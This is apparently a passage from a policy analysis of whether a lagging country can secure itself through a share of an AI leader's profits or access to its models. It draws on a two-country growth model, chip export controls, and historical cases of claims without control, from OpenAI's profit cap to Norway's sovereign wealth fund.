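The payment is always a fifth of A's output, so stopping payment would raise A's income by a quarter in any year. But B becomes less able to punish A for stopping. In year 5, A would gain 61 units by stopping, or 0.66 times B's output, and would face a country with nearly a third of its economic strength. In year 20, A would gain 1,735 units, or 12 times B's output, and B would have very little left for sanctions, sabotage or war. Under Powell's condition, this kind of shift in power makes promises hard to believe.

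A might not even need to stop paying. Like a country that supplies another's AI, it could demand concessions just by threatening to delay a payment.

### Companies that keep their profits

The share example assumed that A's companies pay out all their profits. A fast-growing company often pays no dividends, because it can earn more for its owners by reinvesting. Google went public in 2004, but its parent company, Alphabet, paid its first dividend only in 2024. An investor who bought at the start would have waited 20 years for any cash from the company, which is the full length of the share example.

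Suppose A has to invest 40 per cent of its output to grow by 25 per cent a year. Its companies' profits are 30 per cent of its output, so they could reinvest everything they earn and still need more capital. B would then own a fifth of a very valuable economy but receive no income from it.

B could sell some of its shares to pay for a large defence programme. If investors valued companies at 20 times their yearly profits, B's stake would be worth about 366 in year 5, almost four times its own yearly output. But B would no longer benefit from A's growth through the shares it sold. Most of the investors rich enough to buy them would also probably live in A, whose government could block the sale.

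B would also have to choose when to sell. The stake would double in value about every three years, so an ordinary investor would want to hold it, but a government worried about its security would want to sell early, while it still had time to build something with the money and A still had reason to fear the consequences of freezing B's shares.

### Payments that slow the leader

The effect on B depends heavily on whether A's payments come out of consumption or investment. The table assumed they came out of consumption, so A kept growing at 25 per cent a year. If the same fifth of output came entirely out of investment, A would invest 20 per cent of its output instead of 40. If growth is proportional to investment, A would grow at 12.5 per cent a year.

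After 20 years A would produce about 1,050 instead of 8,674, and B's total income would be 355 instead of 1,879. But B's income would be 42 per cent of what A kept, and if A stopped paying, B's own output would be 14 per cent of A's instead of 1.7 per cent.

B would therefore be poorer but safer, mostly because A had grown more slowly. B's own output would still be 14 per cent of A's if A had destroyed the money instead of giving it to B. To that extent, sharing restrains A, and A would have the same reasons to resist it as any other limit on its growth. If A stopped paying, it could also reinvest the money and return to its faster growth.

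Supporters of sharing often hope to avoid this choice by letting the leader grow at full speed and dividing the result. The leader can keep growing at full speed only if the payments come from money it would otherwise have consumed. It then pulls ahead as fast as it would without the payments, and B's safety depends on what B can do with the money.

### Turning income into capability

B could invest its payments from A instead of spending them on consumption. Suppose B's economy needs to invest 20 per cent of output to grow by 3 per cent, so each unit invested adds 0.15 to yearly output. If B invested every payment at the same return, on top of its usual investment, its own output after 20 years would be about 15 per cent of A's. B would keep the factories and laboratories it had built with the payments even if A stopped paying.

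In A, each unit invested adds 0.625 to yearly output, about four times as much as in B, because A has better technology. If B could invest the same payments with A's technology, its output would reach about 57 per cent of A's. Since B receives the same amount of money in both cases, the difference in its output depends on what A or anyone else is willing to sell it.

B's security depends on A's willingness to pay, the size of the payment, and whether B can buy or build useful capability before A is too far ahead. Nobody has tested the third condition with shared profits, but events in 2026 show what money can buy from the leading AI country.

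### Buying, renting and building chips

China, the leader's main rival, already has ample money for AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, the Chinese government spent an estimated $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, and its organisations employ around 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers, compared with 32 per cent for American ones. Its biggest shortage is of leading-edge chips, whereas a dividend from American AI companies would give it more money.

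The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the policy for Nvidia's H200, which is older than the Blackwell and Rubin chips that China still cannot legally buy. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that Chinese buyers pass checks and that Nvidia ship China no more than half the quantity it shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

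Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended in October. In November it stopped shipping them and did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Beijing had itself been restricting imports to encourage Chinese companies to use domestic chips, giving up some capability in the short term to depend less on the United States later. American controls are therefore not the only cause of the shortage.

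Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A US rule meant to close this route took effect on 19 November.

Under the rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals the maximum output of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers companies from 21 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

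*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need a new authorisation for chips it has already installed if it starts serving certain customers. The United States has therefore claimed some authority over machines it neither owns nor hosts. If a rival spent its AI income on rented computing power, the US government could cut off its access.

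It is too early to measure the rule's effect, because data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

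Some banned chips get past export controls. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Extra income would probably help China somewhat, because it could pay smugglers and middlemen. But China would get fewer chips for its money than a legal buyer would, and could not rely on a steady supply.

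China's other option is to make its own chips. Tom's Hardware lists the peak speed for running AI models as 2 quadrillion operations a second for Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT and 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Huawei could partly make up for this by using many more chips, if Chinese factories could produce them and software could make them work together.

American experience suggests that turning money into chip factories takes many years. In 2020 the United States began offering TSMC incentives to build in Arizona, and TSMC's planned investment there has reached $165 billion. Even so, the Council on Foreign Relations expects the American share of leading-edge chipmaking to reach only around 28 per cent by 2032. By then the world's richest country will have worked on this for 12 years with the best supplier's help, which a rival would have to do without.

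### Access to the best models

B might not need its own chips if it could pay to use A's models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not want to release it widely. On 9 June it released a newer version, Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. The public got Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards.

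Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply, and the government's letter did not specify the security concern. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's Congressional Research Service report, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

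For 18 days, foreign customers, many of them in allied countries, could not use the best American models even though they were able and willing to pay. President Emmanuel Macron argued that Europe needed access to Mythos to protect its infrastructure from cyberattacks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members of the G7 were "quite annoyed and upset".

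The cut-off also hurt the United States, because American customers lost the models too. That gives a leading country some reason not to cut off access often. But Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it had to comply abruptly, and a company with time to check its users' nationality could shut out only foreigners.

At their summit that month, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that members could use the models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. Such access would help Britain or France, but a rival would be deliberately excluded, however many shares it owned.

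In July the White House began deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to two unnamed people cited in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which republished a CNBC report. Until then the AI companies had decided this themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases. If the report is right, a foreign shareholder who persuaded a company to grant access would still need the government's agreement.

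Even uninterrupted access to the leader's AI might not help B develop its own technology. Forethought suggests that American companies could instruct their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy new technology. B could then use the leader's AI to run its hospitals and factories but would still depend on the leader for the next generation of AI.

### How far behind the followers are

Despite these restrictions, followers were only months behind in 2026. In September the software organisation Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The research organisation Epoch AI put the gap between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at six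 to seven months.

Followers kept up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, though several Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. American companies have made this harder by hiding more of their models' reasoning, and Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could widen to about nine months as a result. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that difference comes from a recent change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index.

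Such comparisons also cover only models the testers can use. Developers first release the capabilities that matter most for security, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, to a few selected users. The leader's government could have these capabilities months before they appear in any public ranking.

If A has a nine-month lead, its output is about 18 per cent larger than the follower's when it grows by 25 per cent a year, but eight times as large when it doubles every three months. METR found that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled in a year, so a follower that stays the same number of months behind may still be losing ground.

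For now, a country that can download a model from a few months ago has a substantial share of the leader's capability without anyone's permission. That capability comes from open publication, copying, and chips the country bought, rented or smuggled, not from a share in the leader's profits. In 2026, income has been most useful where sellers were also free to deliver, and the leader has been limiting those cases.

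### Leverage that grows with the leader

Some countries have protection they could not simply buy with dividends. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan produces about 90 per cent of the light-sensitive materials and certain polymers used to make those chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. China dominates the mining and processing of rare earths.

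In the two-country example, such a chokepoint could give A a lasting reason to pay. A gains a fifth of its output by stopping payment. If B could retaliate by withholding a component, and this reduced A's output by a quarter, A would lose more than it gained. This would be as true in year 20 as in year 5 because the loss would grow with A's economy, whereas B's army would become less of a threat as A outgrew it.

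The protection lasts only until A finds another supplier or learns to make the component itself. The slow progress in Arizona suggests this could take more than a decade at today's speed, though advanced AI might shorten that a great deal. B could extend its advantage by using its income to fund more research into the next version of whatever A needs.

### Countries that may not need parity

There are good reasons to question measuring B's security by how close it stays to A, as the analysis above does. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Canada's, but Canada has not spent the past century trying to match American military power. If B cares mainly about living standards and has no serious dispute with A, it might be very happy with an income nearly 19 times what it was at the start of the example.

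Such a country would still have to trust A, but it would need to believe only that A has no wish to harm it. That is easier when the two have long been friendly, as the United States and Canada had been, unlike the United States and China. A government that is content today could also lose power to one that is not, and by then it might be too late to catch up.

Nuclear weapons could protect a less trusting country. France built its nuclear force in the 1960s on the reasoning that it didn't have to match the Soviet Union, only to be able to do more damage than conquering France would be worth. If such a force cost B 3 units a year, it would take about 2 per cent of B's own output in year 20, so B could keep it even if A stopped paying.

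B's best use of early payments would probably be to buy a deterrent, including submarines, mobile missiles and secure communications, while A was still only a few times richer. But if A's technology eventually overcame the deterrent, B would need new defences when it was furthest behind, and might have to buy the technology from A.

A nuclear threat is also credible only against something very serious, such as an invasion. No government is likely to launch missiles because its dividends have stopped or it has lost access to an AI model. Nuclear deterrence might therefore keep B independent while leaving A free to cut off most of B's income.

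## How claims without control have fared in practice

A country that lived on payments from a stronger one would depend on the stronger one's willingness to keep paying. Companies, charities and governments have often likewise held claims on something that someone else controlled. Some received everything they were due, while others got their money back years late or got money instead of the uranium or vaccines they had wanted.

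### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a company beneath it to raise capital. It capped what the company's investors and employees could receive, and everything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit, whose mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI (2019) expected to set lower caps for later investors than for the first ones. It also expected the company, if successful, to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, so the nonprofit stood to receive most of the gains.

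The nonprofit had formal control as well as a claim. Its board ran the company, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors. But the nonprofit had little capital, and the company needed more every year. Press reports in 2023 said the profit cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged any such change, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

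In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published in May, Sam Altman wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many AGI companies. He expected OpenAI to need hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. New investors also wanted the change. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round that spring, could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

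In October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim on everything above the caps. In return it received its 26 per cent of the company's ordinary shares, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more if the share price rises far enough. OpenAI had to compensate the nonprofit for the old claim. A charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose, so anyone who takes them for private gain has to pay full market value, as Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* explained.

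OpenAI did not publish all the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate what the nonprofit lost. But suppose the caps limited investors and employees to $600 billion in total. If OpenAI produced $500 billion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms and would get $130 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI produced $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9.4 trillion under the old terms and would get $2.6 trillion under the new ones, plus whatever the extra shares added, before dilution from later share sales. The nonprofit gained a safer claim on ordinary success but lost most of its claim on extreme success, which OpenAI had designed the cap for.

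Some critics thought the price was far too low. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), also doubted that OpenAI would honour the right to extra shares, because the nonprofit had already lost one claim of this kind.

The people who were supposed to benefit had little recourse. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings reviewed the recapitalization plan for a year alongside her California counterpart. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but Jennings withheld approval until OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would appoint and remove the company's directors and that the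 nonprofit's safety committee could halt the release of a model.

The two attorneys general therefore preserved the nonprofit's formal control, but its claim on extreme profits disappeared. Foreign governments had no part in the decision. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission, but a California jury rejected the case in May 2026 because he had filed it too late, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

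That formal control may have little effect in practice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted the consumer advocate Robert Weissman, who called it "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

The Foundation has so far spent little of its wealth. A tax filing obtained by the New York Times valued its shares and share rights at $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest American charity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02 per cent of its assets. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), it pledged in March 2026 to give $1 billion over the following year, or about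 0.6 per cent of those assets. American law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5 per cent a year, but the Foundation is not classed as one.

### Microsoft in November 2023

By late 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and reportedly had a claim on about 49 per cent of its profits, according to The Decoder. It had very few formal rights over how OpenAI operated. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that these were only the usual protections for a financial investor. Earlier agreements had let Microsoft appoint a director, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement left that right out.

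On 17 November the nonprofit's board fired Altman as chief executive without warning Microsoft. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, later testified that the board should have contacted its largest investor first, and called the board's conduct "amateur city" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

Microsoft could not overrule the board, so it offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It also prepared to hire much of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar's report on Nadella's testimony. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board reinstated Altman on 21 November, and three of the four directors who had approved his dismissal resigned.

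Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came mostly from things Microsoft itself controlled. It supplied OpenAI's computing power, had an exclusive licence to much of OpenAI's technology (though not to AGI), and could afford to hire OpenAI's employees. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it.

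Microsoft came out of the crisis with its claim intact. After the 2025 restructuring, its stake was worth around $135 billion, ten times its investment. It also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and that access now covers AGI, according to Fortune (2025). A rival state with the same stake could not have done what Microsoft did, because the US government would be very unlikely to let it run the company's data centres or hire away its researchers.

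### Iran's uranium and Russia's reserves

France founded Eurodif in 1973 with four other European countries to enrich uranium for power stations. Sweden withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took over its 10 per cent share through a joint company with the French atomic energy agency. Iran also lent $1 billion towards the plant in southern France. In return, it could buy a tenth of the output.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of its nuclear programme and stopped its payments to Eurodif. Iran wanted its loan back, while Eurodif and its French partners wanted compensation for the broken contracts. They persuaded a French court to freeze the money France owed Iran. Iran claimed immunity as a sovereign state, but in 1984 France's highest civil court ruled that immunity did not necessarily protect money connected with the commercial deal in dispute.

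France repaid $330 million in November 1986, while it was trying to free French hostages held in Lebanon by groups that Iran supported. Under a final settlement at the end of 1991, France returned about $1.6 billion in all, including interest. Iran kept its indirect share in Eurodif but not the right to enriched uranium. Iran had broken the agreement first, so the case doesn't show that France would have cheated a reliable partner. But even though Iran got its money back, Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home rather than rely on foreign suppliers.

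Russia's central bank had about $630 billion in reserves when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within days, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze roughly $300 billion of it. Most of the frozen money was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments.

Russia still legally owns these reserves but cannot use them or collect the income from them. As the bonds Russia held matured, Euroclear invested the cash and earned €6.9 billion in interest on it in 2024. The EU has directed most of the resulting profits to Ukraine. In December 2025 it made the freeze indefinite, but its leaders could not agree to lend Ukraine the reserves. They decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead, partly because Belgium feared that it would be liable if Russia won a legal claim. Russia's ownership therefore still limited what the EU did with the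 reserves after nearly four years of war.

Russia's central bank sued Euroclear that month in a Moscow court, which can seize Euroclear's assets in Russia but very little elsewhere. Russia had protected itself better by choosing where to keep its reserves. It cut its dollar holdings after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea, and by 2022 it held about a fifth of its reserves in gold at home and another sixth in Chinese yuan, neither of which the allies could freeze. It had also moved heavily into euros, which turned out to be no safer than dollars. Central banks elsewhere have since bought unusually large amounts of gold, which a foreign government cannot freeze if they store it themselves.

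### Vaccines and genetic data

Iran and Russia were in open conflict with the countries that held their assets. But COVAX, a scheme launched in 2020 to share Covid-19 vaccines, fell far short of its target even though almost every government supported it. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, with donors paying for 92 poorer economies, but didn't deliver its billionth dose until mid-January 2022.

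By the time COVAX had enough money to place large orders, rich countries had reserved much of the early supply. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. In March 2021, as infections surged in India, the government held back exports, and deliveries to COVAX resumed only in November. By the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

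COVAX could sue companies for money but could not force a government to release vaccines. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance that bought COVAX's doses, paid the American company Novavax about $700 million in advance for vaccines that COVAX mostly did not receive. Gavi began arbitration, and Novavax agreed in 2024 to a settlement worth up to $475 million, too late to help people who had needed the vaccines in 2021.

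COVAX still delivered nearly two billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023, and prevented an estimated 2.7 million deaths in the poorer economies. A claim to AI access might also be met late, after the leader needs the promised systems less. That delay would be fine for most medical uses but not for cyber defence.

The Cali Fund is closer to a windfall clause. Governments agreed to create it in 2024 at a United Nations conference on biodiversity in Cali, Colombia, and launched it in February 2025. Drug, cosmetics and seed companies profit from genetic data taken from plants, animals and microbes around the world. The governments decided that large companies using this data should pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue into the fund. At least half would go to indigenous peoples and local communities.

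Under the Cali Fund's formula, a company with $50 billion in revenue would contribute $50 million a year, but payment is voluntary. The fund received its first contribution nine months after its launch, when a small British firm, TierraViva AI, gave $1,000. The intended recipients cannot sue companies that do not pay. National governments could make payment compulsory, but the United States, where many of the largest companies are based, has not joined the biodiversity treaty. The fund also began with hardly any signatories and no way to bind them, whereas the windfall clause would bind any company that signed it.

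### Norway's fund and Britain's railway shares

Norway invests its oil income abroad through a sovereign wealth fund worth about 19.7 trillion kroner ($1.7 trillion) at the end of 2024. Investment returns account for more than half of that. The fund owns around 1.5 per cent of the world's listed companies on average and may not hold more than 10 per cent of the votes in any of them. It pays for about a quarter of the government's budget.

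Norway, a small country, has used its sovereign wealth fund to collect returns worldwide for almost three decades without controlling what it owns. It can vote at shareholder meetings and sue in local courts, but it usually has little influence. In November 2025, for instance, the fund voted its stake of about 1 per cent in Tesla against Elon Musk's pay award, worth up to $1 trillion, but shareholders approved the award with more than three quarters of the votes cast.

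Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost nearly everything it owned in Russia. At the end of 2021 it held about 27 billion kroner in Russian shares, 0.2 per cent of its total value. Norway decided to sell them after Russia invaded Ukraine, but Russia had stopped foreigners from selling, and the fund wrote off most of their value. The loss hardly affected Norway because the fund had spread its money so widely.

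A large stake in a powerful country can also restrict what its owner does. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar because Israel was using the company's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. The US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the sale. In November Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.

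Before the First World War, British investors owned part of the American economy as it outgrew their own, which is the closest precedent for the situation AI might create. The two economies were about the same size in 1870, but by 1913 the American one was 2.3 times as large, according to Angus Maddison's estimates. Foreigners had invested about $7 billion in the United States by 1914. More than half of this was British, and much of it was in railways.

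Most of these investments paid, though some American states had defaulted on their bonds in the 1840s, and Mississippi never repaid foreign holders. In 1934 the Supreme Court ruled that Monaco, which had been given some of Mississippi's bonds, could not sue the state without its consent. But railway companies had no such immunity, and they needed to keep raising money in London.

Britain was able to use its claims to supply itself during the First World War. The government bought or borrowed American shares from its citizens, then sold them or used them as collateral for loans to buy American food and weapons. This depended on American goodwill. In November 1916 the US Federal Reserve warned banks against some kinds of lending to foreign governments, which left Britain dangerously short of dollars until the United States entered the war five months later.

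The same American legal system treated German owners very differently. After declaring war in 1917, the United States seized German property, including the American business of the chemical company Bayer, which it auctioned for $5.3 million in December 1918. A 1928 law provided for the return of 80 per cent of seized property or the proceeds from its sale, but it could not restore Bayer's American business or the American rights to its name.

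### How often governments seize foreign investments

Governments seize foreign companies less often than these examples might suggest. In *Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs* (1980), the political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted 1,535 foreign firms that 76 developing countries took over between 1960 and 1976. He estimated that these were less than 5 per cent of all foreign-owned firms in such countries. Later research by Kobrin and Michael Minor found that seizures peaked at 83 separate acts in 1975 and had almost stopped by the late 1980s. They became more common again in the 2000s, mostly in oil, gas and mining.

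Kobrin thought that governments stopped taking over companies partly because they had learned to get what they wanted through taxes and regulation. Many also needed new foreign capital after the debt crisis of the 1980s. Foreign owners may still have lost a large part of their profits to higher taxes, which the data on takeovers don't include.

The data may also make a stake in an AI leader look safer than it is. Investors avoid countries where they expect to lose their property, so the companies in the count were already in relatively safe countries. The data cover developing countries that took over particular businesses, so they are weak evidence of how a superpower would treat its main rival. An AI company might be more like an oil field than a shoe factory, because it is extremely valuable and governments consider it strategically important.

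### What separates the claims that held

| Claim | Were the two sides hostile? | Was the asset scarce or sensitive? | Did the controller still need the claimant? | What the claimant got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI nonprofit | No | Yes | Less than it needed new investors | Shares in place of the excess profits |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Continued access and a large stake |
| Iran in Eurodif | Yes, after 1979 | Yes | No | Money, but no uranium |
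| Russian reserves | Yes | No | Less than before the war | Legal ownership without use |
| COVAX | No | Yes | No | Most of the doses, two years late |
| Cali Fund | No | No | No | $1,000 in the first nine months |
| Norway in the United States | No | Mostly not | Yes, as one of many investors | Full returns |
| Norway in Russia | Yes, after 2022 | No | No | Almost nothing |
| Britain in American railways | No | No | Yes | Most of the returns |
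| Germany in the United States | Yes, from 1917 | Partly | No | Up to 80 per cent, a decade later |

Hostility between countries had the biggest effect on whether financial claims were honored. The United States paid British owners but seized the assets of German ones, and Norway's fund lost its Russian shares while its American shares did very well. But bad relations did not always lead to an immediate freeze. Western governments left Russia's reserves alone when it annexed Crimea in 2014, and froze them only when it launched a full invasion of Ukraine.

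Scarcity mattered more when the claimant wanted the asset itself, and good relations protect access to an asset less well than they protect dividends from it. India wanted to vaccinate its own people first, though it was not hostile to the countries waiting for COVAX's vaccines. In June 2026, American officials cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models for security reasons, and friendly governments lost access too.

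Courts helped claimants most against companies. Gavi recovered part of its money from Novavax, and Delaware's attorney general could make demands of OpenAI. But a state can ignore a judgment if claimants can't seize its property. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia spent more than a decade challenging the award, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected its final appeal in October 2025. The shareholders still had to find Russian assets abroad that they could seize.

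The size of a country's foreign holdings is, on its own, a poor guide to whether they will be frozen or seized. Norway's claims are several times larger than the Russian reserves that the allies froze, yet Norway can use its money freely. Large total foreign holdings may even provide some protection. Foreigners own more than $30 trillion of American securities, and if the United States seized a friendly country's shares, other investors might sell theirs, though a seizure aimed only at China would alarm them less.

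The controller's expected future needs explain more of these outcomes. American railways honoured British claims partly because they would soon need more British capital. OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers in 2023, and in 2025 it needed new investors, who disliked the profit cap. The nonprofit had to consent, but it had little else to offer. Companies that owed the Cali Fund money had already obtained the genetic data, so they had little to lose by not paying.

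A rival that bought AI shares today would have some protection by this test, because the leading companies still need enormous amounts of capital and the United States still depends on foreign suppliers. But the relationship would be hostile from the start, and the rival's claim would be on one of the world's most sensitive technologies. The closest comparison would be Russia's reserves before 2022, which were safe as long as the conflict stayed below a certain level.

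Ten cases can't prove any of this. Researchers studied several of them because something went wrong, and overlooked thousands of investors who collected ordinary dividends. Hostility also tends to reduce trade and make courts less effective, so it is hard to tell which of the three caused the damage. Intelsat and the Coal and Steel Community gave their members votes as well as benefits, so they are weak evidence about claims without control.

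None of the controlling countries was growing as fast as the AI scenarios assume. The United States economy took 43 years to grow from roughly the size of Britain's to 2.3 times as large, and its railways needed British money for most of that time. At the growth rates in the two-country example, 25 and 3 per cent a year, the faster of two initially equal economies would be 2.3 times as large as the other after a little over four years. A leader growing that fast might need its rival's capital when it sold the shares but no longer need it by the time the first large dividends were due.
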